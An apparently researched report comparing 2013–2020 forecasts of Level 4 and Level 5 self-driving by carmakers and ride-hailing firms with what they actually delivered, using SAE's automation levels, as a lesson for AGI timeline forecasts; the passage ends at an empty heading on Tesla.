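# Forecasts of Level 4 and Level 5 self-driving: what was predicted, what happened, and what it suggests for AGI dates

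## What do the driving levels mean, and when is a forecast met?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to continuously do part or all of a human driver's work. Engineers sort it into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A person still drives at the lower levels, with help, but at Levels 4 and 5 nobody in the vehicle needs to be able to drive. Between about 2015 and 2020, carmakers, taxi companies, analysts and academics predicted when those top two levels would arrive, mostly giving dates between 2018 and 2022. Forecasters now predict dates for the upper levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in much the same way, so the accuracy of the driving forecasts is worth checking carefully.

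On 16 August 2016, Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" working in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. Electrek printed the full press release in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016).

Ford was more specific than most, giving a level, a year and a line of business, but its forecast is still hard to score. *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* (Korosec, 2016) reports that Ford gave no number for "high volume", and adds that a car of this kind might work only in a specific area within a city. If Ford had had twenty cars carrying paying passengers around one district in December 2021, a lenient judge would have passed the forecast and a strict one would have failed it on volume. The date is also unclear, since the press release said "in 2021"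 and Ford's own web page said "by 2021", which could mean a year earlier. Nobody can score the pledge without first deciding what level, place, scale and date would count.

### Who steers, who watches, who takes over

The levels come from J3016, a document that SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) first issued in January 2014. SAE took most of the scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a higher level, Level 5. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization jointly wrote the 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

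In this scheme, driving means the second-by-second work of steering, accelerating, braking, noticing and responding to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include deciding where to go and when. Three questions about driving in this sense distinguish Levels 0 to 4 from one another, and a fourth, about where the system can operate, distinguishes Level 4 from Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who takes over when something fails? | Limited to set conditions? |
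|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system, one task each | Human | Human | Yes |
| 2 | Partial | System | Human | Human | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Human, when asked | Yes |
| 4 | High | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | No |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1. Combining it with automatic lane-centring makes a Level 2 system, but the human must watch the road at all times because the system cannot recognise some events. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level, since it acts only for a moment.

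At Level 3 the human may look away. When the system fails or meets a situation outside its limits, it prompts the human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that Ford's engineers could find no way to keep people ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles these situations without a human. In SAE's example, a Level 4 taxi that develops a fault in the city centre it serves puts on its hazard lights, pulls over to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. A system that can do this in most cases but sometimes needs a person is still Level 3, and SAE rules out calling it a "partial" Level 4.

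SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists new terms for remote support and a sharper line between Levels 3 and 4 among the revision's main changes. *Remote assistance* means that a distant human gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle (one with nobody aboard who is responsible for driving or stopping it) when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving, so it remains Level 4. If the distant human steers or brakes in real time, that is *remote driving*, which SAE does not regard as automation. A system that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over after a failure is Level 3. There is a separate dispute about whether a service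 that relies on remote assistance is what the forecasters promised, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) doubts that it is in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

Two of SAE's rules make forecasts hard to score. First, a level applies to a feature while it is switched on, not to the whole car, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature that parks it. Second, no test can establish a level. The manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the feature to do, so a prototype with a test driver at the wheel, ready to intervene, is Level 4 if its maker intends the finished product to be Level 4. Read literally, a promise of "a Level 4 vehicle by 2020" is close to a promise about the company's own intentions. A useful forecast has to name something outsiders can see, such as an empty driver's seat.

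### The operating domain

SAE calls the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is designed to drive its "operational design domain", shortened here to *operating domain*. At Levels 1 to 4 this domain is limited, sometimes severely. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A vehicle limited to a mapped area is *geofenced*.

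Level 4 therefore covers very different vehicles. A shuttle that follows one route around a university campus is Level 4, and so is a taxi that goes anywhere in a large city in ordinary traffic. SAE International even counts the people movers that have run between airport terminals for decades on fixed, walled-off tracks, because they need no driver and handle their own failures. By that interpretation, Level 4 already existed long before anyone forecast it for 2020.

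A Level 5 system is not limited to an operating domain. It must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in any conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. In a white-out snowstorm, it may pull over and wait. SAE still counts a car as Level 5 if it drives everywhere in the United States but stops at the Canadian border for legal or commercial reasons. So a geofence alone does not show that a system falls short of Level 5. It depends on the reason for the geofence, which outsiders often cannot determine because companies also set these boundaries with revenue and risk in mind.

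SAE calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", so a higher number does not mean that a system is better, is more sophisticated or will arrive later. The same document also describes SAE's distinctions as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels". The two statements are consistent if the progression is in the division of labour. At each step from Level 0 to Level 4, the system takes over one more part of the human's job, and at Level 5 there are no longer limits on the conditions it can drive in. Difficulty does not follow the same order. SAE points out that a Level 3 car for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to engineer than a Level 4 airport shuttle, and the shuttles did come first.

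Most forecasters nevertheless treated the levels as successive steps. Ford, for example, wrote that by mass-producing a Level 4 vehicle it would reach the highest level of automation of any carmaker to date. Treating the levels this way makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that the time the industry took to get from Level 1 to Level 2 helps predict the time from Level 2 to Level 4, or from 4 to 5. The definitions don't make the gaps equal, and the size of the operating domain can matter more than the level.

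### What a forecast might mean

The driving level alone does little to settle whether a forecast was met, so it helps to list events that an observer could check, roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. **A demonstration.** A vehicle drives itself over a chosen route on a chosen day, perhaps on a closed course or with a *safety monitor*, an employee in the vehicle who can intervene. Success proves that the thing is possible, and says little about how often it would fail.
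2. **A trip with nobody responsible aboard.** The vehicle runs driverless on a public road, empty or with passengers only. The company is now relying on the system to handle its own failures, but one trip is enough to meet the threshold.
3. **A paid public service in one city.** Any member of the public can hail and pay for a driverless *robotaxi*, day after day. The operating domain may still be a few districts in good weather.
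4. **Service in many cities.** The same system works across different streets, climates and local rules, which is the first real evidence that success in one operating domain carries over to others.
5. **A car sold to private buyers.** The owner can ride in it for complete trips with nobody responsible for driving. Those words are needed, because a car that only parks itself can also be Level 4.
6. **Level 5.** The car goes wherever and whenever a competent human could drive.

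The order is not fixed. Ford expected private sales to come well after taxis, towards the end of the 2020s. Its chief technology officer, Raj Nair, told Korosec that the cars would at first cost too much to sell to consumers. Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found the PATH transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, expected a different order. In June 2016, in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, he expected the most common form of Level 4 within ten years to be private cars that drove themselves only on designated stretches of freeway. Such cars would put Level 4 in private hands without meeting the fifth threshold, since a human would still have to drive to and from the freeway.

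Many of the benefits that people expected from self-driving depended on reaching Level 5. SAE notes that only a Level 5 vehicle would do everything for someone who cannot drive that a car does for someone who can. Litman (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, argues that most of the predicted benefits require Level 5. Litman's forecast also shows how easily the term can be used loosely. He thinks Level 5 vehicles may be on sale in some places by the late 2020s, at high cost and with "limited performance", and he expects the first autonomous cars on the market to fail sometimes to reach a destination because of bad weather or unmapped roads. If a car has those limits by design, SAE would class it as Level 4.

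"Self-driving by 2020" is even vaguer. SAE advises against the word "self-driving" because people use it for a car with no driver present, a car in which nobody aboard is doing the driving, and a car that automates any part of the driving. The forecast came true in 2007 if it means a demonstration in traffic, but if it means Level 5, it was false in 2020 and is still false now. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, classed the taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, as Level 4 and treated Level 5 as a step still to come. Once 2020 arrived, a company could pick whichever meaning suited it. Shladover thought the vagueness was partly deliberate, with marketers wording their material to allow many interpretations and journalists preferring the most exciting one.

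The common meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed since the forecasts were made. Brooks recalls that people first imagined a family car that nobody needed to drive, either from inside or remotely, and that the phrase now brings to mind a taxi service. This is a shift from the fifth threshold to the third, so scoring an old forecast by today's meaning is too lenient.

### Expectations in 2015

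The optimism of the mid-2010s had a basis in fact. On 13 March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the 15 finalists completed the route. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's "Stanley" won in 6 hours 53 minutes (DARPA, 2014). On 3 November 2007 DARPA held a contest at a former air force base, where the vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions among human-driven cars and one another. DARPA calls it the first time that autonomous vehicles had dealt with both kinds of traffic in an urban setting. Six finished, led by Carnegie Mellon University's "Boss" in just over four hours. In less than four years the field had gone from no finishers in an empty desert to six in simulated city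 traffic. These were all demonstrations on closed courses, but it is easy to see why people expected rapid progress to continue.

Google went on to develop a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and favoured going straight to full self-driving without a series of driver aids in between. Carmakers had also begun to name years. On 27 August 2013 Nissan (2013) promised "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles by the year 2020", without specifying a level. Others described the promise in stronger terms. A news report of the same day, *Nissan to have self-driving car on market in 2020* (2013), described motorists leaving the computer fully in charge. Vision Systems Design's *NASA partners with Nissan on self-driving cars* later described the 2020 cars as able to cope with nearly all situations, including city driving. In June 2016 Shladover wrote that no one expected Level 5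 cars on the market by 2020, although many people presumably had Level 5 in mind when they heard Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, name that year.

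## What did carmakers promise for 2020 to 2022?

Ghosn had already narrowed the 2020 pledge two years before Shladover's article. Under the broader pledge of August 2013, Nissan planned to sell the cars at "realistic prices" and to offer the technology across its whole range within two vehicle generations. It also offered elderly and disabled people the prospect of "true independence and mobility", which implies a car that needs no driver. The technology Nissan was demonstrating at the time did much less. It could keep an electric Nissan Leaf in its lane on a highway, change lanes and avoid collisions.

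According to *Nissan's driverless car?* in The Christian Science Monitor, Ghosn set out the plan in stages in July 2014. Nissan would sell a system for motorway traffic in 2016, then add lane changes by 2018 and city junctions before the end of the decade. A driver would stay behind the wheel and in control throughout, which makes this a Level 2 plan. Ghosn said that fully self-driving cars were "a long way from commercial reality".

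In September 2017, Nissan and its partners Renault and Mitsubishi announced a six-year plan to launch 40 vehicles by 2022 with various degrees of autonomy, "all the way to fully autonomous capability" (Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi, *Renault, Nissan & Mitsubishi Motors to Strengthen Cooperation*, 2017). They also planned to run a ride-hailing service with "robo-vehicles". *Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi Alliance*, a summary by the car-industry data company MarkLines, dates the highly autonomous urban vehicles to 2020 and the fully autonomous ones to 2022. In *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues count the 2022 date as a two-year postponement of the 2013 pledge. That is fair if the pledge meant full automation, but if it meant what Ghosn described in 2014, Nissan had left the 2020 date unchanged and added a harder target for 2022.

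In November 2017 Nissan showed a prototype on public roads in Tokyo that drove itself all the way to a chosen destination, through city streets and busy junctions. It had 12 cameras, nine radars and six laser scanners, and Nissan planned "real-world use from 2020" (Nissan, 2017). ProPILOT, the system Nissan was then selling, handled driving in a single lane of a motorway. By March 2018 Nissan also aimed to put ProPILOT into 20 models in 20 markets by 2022, according to MarkLines' *Nissan aims to sell 1 million electrified vehicles a year by 2022*. Nissan could meet that target without improving the system. It did improve ProPILOT, and from 2019 it sold a version in Japan that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. Drivers still had to watch the road, so Nissan's product was at Level 2 in both 2020 and 2022.

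### Other pledges to private buyers

Volvo made a narrower promise that was easier to check. In July 2016 its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, described an ambition to have a car that could drive "fully autonomously on the highway by 2021", as Cars.com reported in *Volvo Plans to Sell Car With Self-Driving Capability by 2021*. Two years later Henrik Green, a senior vice president, said a feature called Highway Assist would drive a customer's XC90, the company's large SUV, on a limited set of roads while the people inside slept. Engadget (2018) classed the feature as Level 4, and whether the occupants can sleep is a reasonable test of that level. Shladover expected this kind of car to be the most common form of Level 4.

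When Green spoke, the XC90 already had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and it still had nothing higher at the end of 2021. In January 2022 Volvo Cars announced Ride Pilot, another feature for unsupervised highway driving. The company planned to offer it by subscription on a forthcoming electric SUV, first in California, and only after verifying that the feature was safe.

Toyota's pledge is vaguer. In May 2020, IEEE Spectrum listed Toyota and Nissan among the companies that had promised five years earlier to have self-driving cars in 2020. According to the survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), Toyota announced a $2.8 billion investment in March 2018 in a new company whose goal was an electric self-driving car by 2020. Neither source gives an SAE level for the goal. Toyota's cars on sale in 2020 reached Level 2, so Toyota missed its pledge if "self-driving" meant that the driver could stop paying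 attention.

Continental, a German car parts supplier, gave a later date, saying in June 2016 that it would be ready to produce fully automated cars by 2025. It repeated that date in September 2018, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues note. Outsiders can't easily check whether a supplier is "ready for production", because a carmaker must still order the parts and build the car.

### BMW's car for drivers and fleets

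On 1 July 2016, BMW, the chipmaker Intel and the camera-system company Mobileye announced that they would put "highly and fully automated driving" into series production by 2021, beginning with a BMW model called the iNEXT. The plan covered both private cars and taxis. German companies often used "highly automated" for Level 3 and "fully automated" for Level 4. If BMW used the terms this way, it was promising Levels 3 and 4, although the words resemble SAE's names for Levels 4 and 5.

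BMW Group (2016) was less definite about Level 5 and taxis. It said that its technology "would enable" a car to reach Level 5 "on a technical level", and that this created "the opportunity for self-driving fleets by 2021", which did not commit the company to running any. In the headline, BMW promised fully autonomous driving on the streets by 2021 without these qualifications.

In September 2018 BMW presented a concept version of the car. BMW Group's *The BMW Vision iNEXT. Future focused* describes one mode for driving and another for being driven, in which the steering wheel "retracts slightly" to make room. Engadget had described the coming production car as Level 3, while Autocar Malaysia's *First Clues To BMW’s 2021 Autonomous SUV* put the concept at Level 4. BMW's development chief, Klaus Fröhlich, said in the same article that BMWs would always have a steering wheel, but a Level 4 car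 can have one too. The production car arrived on time in 2021 as the iX, but it was Level 2.

### Taxis from Daimler and Bosch

Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, and Bosch, the largest car-parts supplier, pledged on 4 April 2017 to bring both Level 4 and Level 5 driving to city roads by the beginning of the next decade (PR Newswire, *Bosch and Daimler join forces to work on fully automated, driverless system*, 2017). Customers would order a car or taxi from a fleet by smartphone and it would come to them, but Bosch said this would happen only "within a predetermined urban area". A system limited to one area is Level 4, so the companies seem to have used "Level 5" to mean that nobody had to be in the driver's seat.

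"The beginning of the next decade" is also a vague date, but the two companies had no driverless taxi service in 2020 or 2021, and the Mercedes cars then on sale were Level 2. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) reports that Mercedes and Honda later became the first traditional carmakers to announce Level 3 cars for sale, and that Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise led at Level 4.

### Ford's 2021 taxi

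Ford promised a taxi with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, according to the press release that Electrek printed. If the self-driving technology wasn't ready, the taxi would be useless, while BMW could still sell the iNEXT as an ordinary car with driver assistance.

Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, said the company had "abandoned the stepping-stone approach" because of the handover problem. It would sell cars that people drove with some assistance, and separately build cars in which passengers had no responsibility for driving.

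The other details were much less settled than the date. *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* (Sage and Lienert, 2016) reports that Ken Washington, Ford's head of research, said Ford wanted to signal its intentions even though it had not decided key elements. Ford had not said which cities would come first, how large the vehicle would be or whether it would work with a company such as Uber or Lyft. Fields expected to start in crowded urban areas with help from local governments, partly because experimental vehicles of the time needed clear lane markings.

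Nair told Sage and Lienert that private buyers would probably have to wait until 2025 or later, and Fields would not say how many years after 2021 it would be. Fields told analysts at IHS Automotive that taxis could bear the high initial cost because a taxi company could save the driver's wages, which cost more than the vehicle or its maintenance. A hurried reader could easily have missed the distinction between taxis and private cars in the Los Angeles Times' *In race to get driverless cars on the road, Ford speeds ahead*, which described a strategy to make the cars "available for sale by 2021" before explaining that taxis would come first. The article also called Ford the first company to commit to a date, although BMW had done so six weeks earlier and Nissan three years before that.

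Ford's 2016 press release did not mention a geofence, but its web page placed the 2021 service "within geo-fenced areas". Nair had already told IHS Automotive at the launch that the service would be geofenced and would run in weather that suited the sensors. Places with heavy snowfall were excluded, even though Ford advertised its tests in snow in the press release. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Ford plans to mass produce a 'no driver required' autonomous vehicle* that Ford was not promising a car that could go everywhere a human driver can.

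In the press release, Ford planned about 30 test cars in 2016 and three times as many in 2017. On the web page, Ford gave 30 for 2017 and 90 for 2018. This put the test programme a year later, but the launch date stayed the same.

Ford kept the 2021 date for more than three and a half years. In November 2018 it gave some idea of what it meant by "high volume". MIT Technology Review's *Ford wants to launch a fleet of thousands of self-driving cars* (2018) reported that Ford wanted a fleet of thousands in 2021, with rides at less than half the price of existing ride-hailing if the cars ran day and night and carried interactive adverts. Ford's website still gave 2021 in May 2019, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues.

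By late 2019 Ford had narrowed its planned service. Bryan Salesky, head of Argo AI, which was developing Ford's driving system, wrote that the car would work only in a specific area of a city and with a limited top speed. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* placed it at the lower end of Level 4. In April 2020 Ford delayed the launch to 2022 because of the pandemic, it said, according to Fox Business' *Ford delays autonomous vehicle service to 2022*. Volkswagen had also invested in Argo by then. Ford planned to start with an adapted Escape Hybrid, an ordinary SUV, according to Carmudi's *Ford releases updates in its autonomous driving development*.

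Ford had no driverless service at the end of 2021 or 2022. The most advanced system it was selling in 2021 was BlueCruise, a Level 2 system for hands-free driving on mapped highways. Ford closed Argo in October 2022 and turned towards Level 3, which it had meant to skip.

### Pledges and products compared

| Company | Pledge | Intended users | Due | What it had at the due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
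| Nissan | "Autonomous Drive" in several models (2013) | Private buyers | 2020 | ProPILOT, Level 2 |
| Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi | Cars up to full autonomy; ride-hailing (2017) | Both | 2022 | ProPILOT, Level 2; no driverless service |
| Toyota | Electric self-driving car, level unstated (2018) | Unstated | 2020 | Driver assistance, Level 2 |
| Volvo | Unsupervised driving on some highways (2016, 2018) | Private buyers | 2021 | Pilot Assist, Level 2 |
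| BMW | Levels 3 and 4 in production; basis for fleets (2016) | Both | 2021 | iX, Level 2; no driverless service |
| Daimler and Bosch | City taxis at "Levels 4 and 5" (2017) | Fleets | About 2020–21 | No driverless service; Mercedes cars at Level 2 |
| Ford | High-volume Level 4 taxi without controls (2016) | Fleets | 2021 | No driverless service; BlueCruise, Level 2 |
| Continental | Ready to produce fully automated cars (2016) | Carmakers | 2025 | No such car on sale from the carmakers above |

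Carmakers were selling Level 2 systems when they made most of these pledges and were still selling them when the dates arrived. The systems had improved, but the driver still had to watch the road. Companies that missed a date for private buyers usually had a car to sell, often with a name close to the promised one, while companies that missed a date for taxis had no service at all, a difference that the automation level doesn't show.

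### Privately owned cars in late 2026

Apart from Tesla's cars and the few with Level 3 systems, the most capable private cars of late 2026 are still at Level 2. The better systems steer, change lanes and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Some, especially in China, also follow a route through city streets and handle junctions under the driver's supervision. In July 2014 Ghosn described something close to this for the end of that decade, so the modest version of Nissan's plan has proved achievable, though years late and mostly in other companies' cars.

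None of the carmakers in the table sells a car that can take its owner on complete trips with nobody responsible for driving. In 2026, Litman still describes the first such cars as a future event. The independence that Nissan offered in 2013 to elderly or disabled people who cannot drive is so far available only as a driverless taxi ride, in cities that have the service.

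## What did American robotaxi and ride-hailing companies forecast?

Lyft, the second-largest American ride-hailing company, made the boldest public forecast. In September 2016, its co-founder and president, John Zimmer, predicted in *Lyft Co-Founder* that a "fully autonomous fleet" would handle most of the company's rides "across the country" within five years. This forecast is easier to score than Ford's pledge because it gives a specific measure, the share of Lyft's rides. It is also much harder to meet, since Lyft would need driverless service in many cities and enough vehicles to outnumber its human drivers.

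According to Digital Trends' *Lyft president*, Zimmer expected Lyft's self-driving cars to follow fixed routes in 2017, then choose their own routes in areas with speeds under 25 miles an hour, and drive in all areas at all speeds in 2020. That last stage would be close to Level 5. He thought private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. He still expected Lyft to need more human drivers than ever, because people without cars would take so many more rides.

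Timothy Carone of the University of Notre Dame disagreed. He told Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, that cars that could carry people without human help were probably at least a decade away, and that until then remote operators would take over when cars got into trouble.

Lyft later repeated the forecast in slides introducing Level5, its self-driving unit. It kept the wording "within five years", which implied a deadline later than September 2021. When the original deadline came, people still drove nearly all of Lyft's passengers, and Lyft had sold Level5. Gizmodo listed the forecast that year among those that had failed. In 2022, Zimmer said the technology would not replace drivers for at least another decade, according to The Conversation. Private car ownership has not ended in any major American city.

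### Uber's internal projections

HuffPost reported that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, promised in 2016 to get rid of human drivers in four years. Uber's more detailed numbers became public only because Waymo sued the company over trade secrets in 2017 and the court later unsealed many of the documents.

Uber used a financial model called Rubicon to estimate how many self-driving vehicles it might run and where. In May 2016 it projected 13,000 vehicles in 2019, and by September it had raised that to more than 75,000. According to a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019), Uber also expected to need no safety monitors by 2020 and to have tens of thousands of driverless taxis in 13 of the largest cities in 2022.

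It is unclear which year the 75,000 forecast was for. *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (2017) reproduces sworn testimony in which Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, was asked whether a breakthrough had changed the projections "from 13,000 units in 2019 to over 75,000 units". Both numbers seem to be for 2019, which would mean that Uber raised its forecast for that year almost sixfold in four months. But FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* gives 2022 for the 75,000, which would make it a forecast for a later stage of growth. Meyhofer did not clarify the year, saying only that the results were "highly speculative" and that the assumptions changed from one report to the next.

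It is also disputed whether these were forecasts at all. Meyhofer described the model as "a set of knobs you turn" to explore what a business would require, and said 13 cities was one scenario among many. Some presentations carried a prominent warning that the results depended on assumptions about costs and the pace of the technology. But both sides in the lawsuit had a motive for their position, since Waymo could claim more in damages if Uber had expected big profits, and Uber was paying Bratic, an accountant, to argue that the projections were unreliable.

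In *Order Excluding Michael Wagner, Restricting Use of Financial Evidence at Trial*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California records that an Uber analyst, Nina Qi, treated deployment in 13 cities by 2022 as the "baseline" and 30 cities as the "optimistic" case. In the baseline case, she estimated that reaching the market a year sooner would be worth $836 million. The testimony about vetting concerns Qi's slide, and ten other people were the main creators of the model itself, so Fast Company may have gone too far in concluding that nobody at Uber had vetted the deployment figures. The word "baseline" suggests that somebody at Uber considered 13 cities a reasonable central case, although the company never publicly committed to it.

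Some of Uber's executives were more cautious under oath. Emil Michael, a former senior vice president, testified in July 2017 that earning revenue without a safety monitor was "still years away". By April 2019 Uber was telling prospective shareholders that it expected competitors to launch at scale first (Axios, *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks*, 2019).

Uber had no driverless taxis in 2019 or 2020. Its managers had hoped that by autumn 2019 the prototype would give passengers only one bad experience every ten miles or so, according to Gizmodo. But *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business* (Peers) summarised reporting from September 2020 that the car could not go more than half a mile without a problem. One person who had worked on the project thought the prototypes were better than the data indicated, but Uber had also failed to automate a one-mile shuttle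 between two of its offices in Pittsburgh. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 (Domonoske, 2020, *Uber Sells Its Autonomous Vehicle Research Division*).

In October 2025, Uber announced a larger but less firmly dated goal of 100,000 robotaxis, using technology from the chipmaker Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) gives 2027 as the start of the expansion but says only that Uber will reach the full number "eventually".

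### Why the numbers were so large

Kalanick blamed the high cost of a ride on the "other dude in the car", as The Star (2019) recalled. Payments to drivers were the biggest expense for both Uber and Lyft, according to Krisher. The reasoning is easiest to follow as a fraction:

*Cost per paid mile = daily cost of the car, its upkeep and whoever or whatever drives it ÷ miles driven that day with a passenger aboard*

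As an invented example, suppose a car costs $60 a day, its driver costs $200, and together they cover 100 paid miles. Each mile then costs $2.60. If a driving system and its support staff replace the driver for $60 a day, each mile costs $1.20. The car can also run through the night, since it has no driver who needs sleep. If it then covers 200 paid miles and the extra wear raises the total daily cost to $150, each mile costs 75 cents.

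That last figure can be compared with the cost of owning a car, which Zimmer put at $9,000 a year, or 75 cents a mile for somebody who drives 12,000 miles. He expected most city-dwellers to give up their cars once robotaxis cost less than that. Demand would rise, the robotaxis would spend less time empty, and their cost per mile would fall again. Forecasters who believed this had good reason to plan for tens of thousands of vehicles, since a small fleet would miss most of the benefit.

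The plan saves no money until the car runs without a human. If the car carries a $200 safety monitor and drives only 100 paid miles, the cost rises to $3.20 a mile, more than the ordinary taxi. Bratic made the same point about Uber, that an operator would pay for both the driver and the automated system as long as regulators required someone at the wheel. So a company could carry passengers for years in cars with monitors without getting any closer to the savings that had justified the plan.

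A ride-hailing company also doesn't save all of a driver's pay by removing the driver. Lyft's and Uber's drivers usually supply their own cars and pay for fuel and cleaning, and a company with a driverless fleet has to cover those costs itself. The journalists Izabella Kaminska and Jamie Powell examined Uber's share-offering documents in 2019 and, according to a summary on DSHR's Blog (2019), found that the economics of its driverless fleet did not work.

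In January 2020 Fortune (2020) found that Waymo was charging about as much in Phoenix as Uber and Lyft. These early fares did little to settle the argument, because a company can set fares above or below its costs, but passengers were not yet getting the cheap rides that Zimmer's forecast depended on.

The other assumption was that a service that worked in one city could be copied in others. Software costs almost nothing to duplicate, so if a system could drive in Phoenix, the next city might need little more than a map, some cars and a depot. Uber's forecast of 13 cities by 2022 and Zimmer's "across the country" both require something like this. But cities differ in their weather, streets and laws. In 2017 New York still had a 1967 law requiring a hand on the wheel, and Washington, D.C. required a driver in the control seat, ready to take over. In an internal presentation of March 2017,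 which Bratic quotes, Waymo staff counted about 20 major challenges to their "ideal scaling strategy" and thought there would be many more.

### Cruise, nuTonomy and Zoox

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hoped to open a single commercial service in San Francisco by the end of 2019. It had been carrying its own employees around the city since 2017, with safety monitors at the wheel. GearBrain's *We're halfway through 2020, so where is my self-driving car?* (2020) reports that Cruise postponed the launch in July 2019. At the end of that year, the public still could not hail its cars. Cruise did later open a driverless service in San Francisco, which by Brooks's account was the first regular one in the centre of a major American city.

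nuTonomy, a start-up that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose a smaller and more orderly place. In August 2016 it began giving free rides to invited passengers in a business district of Singapore, with an engineer in the front seat, and aimed to run a driverless taxi service in the city-state in 2018. It was ahead of Uber's first passenger rides in Pittsburgh by a few weeks. In 2018, though, its cars still had people at the wheel.

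Zoox, a Californian company, aimed to start a robotaxi service in 2020 using a vehicle it was designing from scratch, with no steering wheel and no fixed front or back. It unveiled the vehicle that December, but the public could not yet ride in it. At the start of 2026, Brooks ranked Zoox second among American robotaxi services, very far behind Waymo.

### Waymo's orders and the million trips

According to HuffPost, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that autonomous cars would be a reality for "ordinary people" within five years. By 2018 Google's self-driving project had become Waymo, and its forecasts came as vehicle orders.

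In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars would join Waymo's driverless service, "serving a potential one million trips per day". Two months later FCA US (2018), the maker of Chrysler cars, announced an agreement to supply Waymo with up to 62,000 more minivans from late 2018, in addition to the 600 it had already delivered. Waymo planned to start the service in Phoenix and then expand to the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo to Buy Up to 62,000 More Chrysler Minivans* (2018).

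A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car. Each car would have to complete a trip every 29 minutes around the clock, including the time spent driving to the passenger, charging and cleaning, and there would have to be enough customers overnight. Fortune (2018) reported that Waymo could "theoretically" provide that many trips. Route Fifty (2018) questioned the number of trips per car but gave 2020 as the year. Jaguar Land Rover's schedule rules out 2020, because the cars would only start joining the driverless fleet that year and all 20,000 would take two years to build. The million trips therefore couldn't fairly be expected before about 2022.

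Neither order committed Waymo to much. Both were for "up to" a certain number of vehicles, and Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo gave no completion date for the 62,000 minivans. The minivan order could therefore hardly fail as a forecast, but if it reflected how many Waymo thought it might soon need, Waymo badly overestimated. In January 2020, roughly 100 of its minivans were carrying passengers in Phoenix, and about 1,500 people used the service each month. Even at 50 daily trips each, those minivans would have provided 5,000 trips a day.

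### The Phoenix launch of December 2018

Waymo also promised in the Jaguar announcement that later in 2018 it would launch the world's first self-driving transport service that the public could call with an app. It opened Waymo One in Chandler and other suburbs of Phoenix on 5 December 2018. Nextgov's *Finally, the Self-Driving Car* (2018) called it "the end of the beginning" and described it as a taxi service that normal people would use for trips to a shop or volleyball practice.

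Waymo launched its service on schedule, and customers could order paid rides through an app. But the launch met the forecast only nominally, because the service was neither driverless nor open to everyone. Trained Waymo employees still sat behind the wheel, so it saved nothing on wages, and the first customers came from a few hundred people already in its trial programme.

Waymo used monitors even though it had already shown that it could complete some trips without them. In October 2015, one of its cars carried a passenger through Austin, Texas, with no steering wheel, pedals or test driver. In the March 2018 announcement, Waymo described itself as the only company with a fleet on public roads that had nobody in the front seat. But it was not ready to offer driverless trips to every paying customer.

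Waymo removed human monitors from its cars gradually. In July 2020, according to GearBrain, it was running driverless cars in about half of its 100-square-mile service area. Passengers had volunteered for an early-access scheme and signed non-disclosure agreements, and an engineer followed in a second car, ready to step in. Expansion beyond Phoenix was slower still. In January 2020, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told Fortune (2020) only that the company was "considering" expanding to other cities.

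In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides in Phoenix to the general public, as Planetizen's *Waymo One Now Offering Fully Autonomous Rides to the General Public* (2020) reported. That was 22 months after the official launch, five years after the ride in Austin, and four years after Carone had said such cars were at least a decade away.

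## How did Tesla's dates fare?

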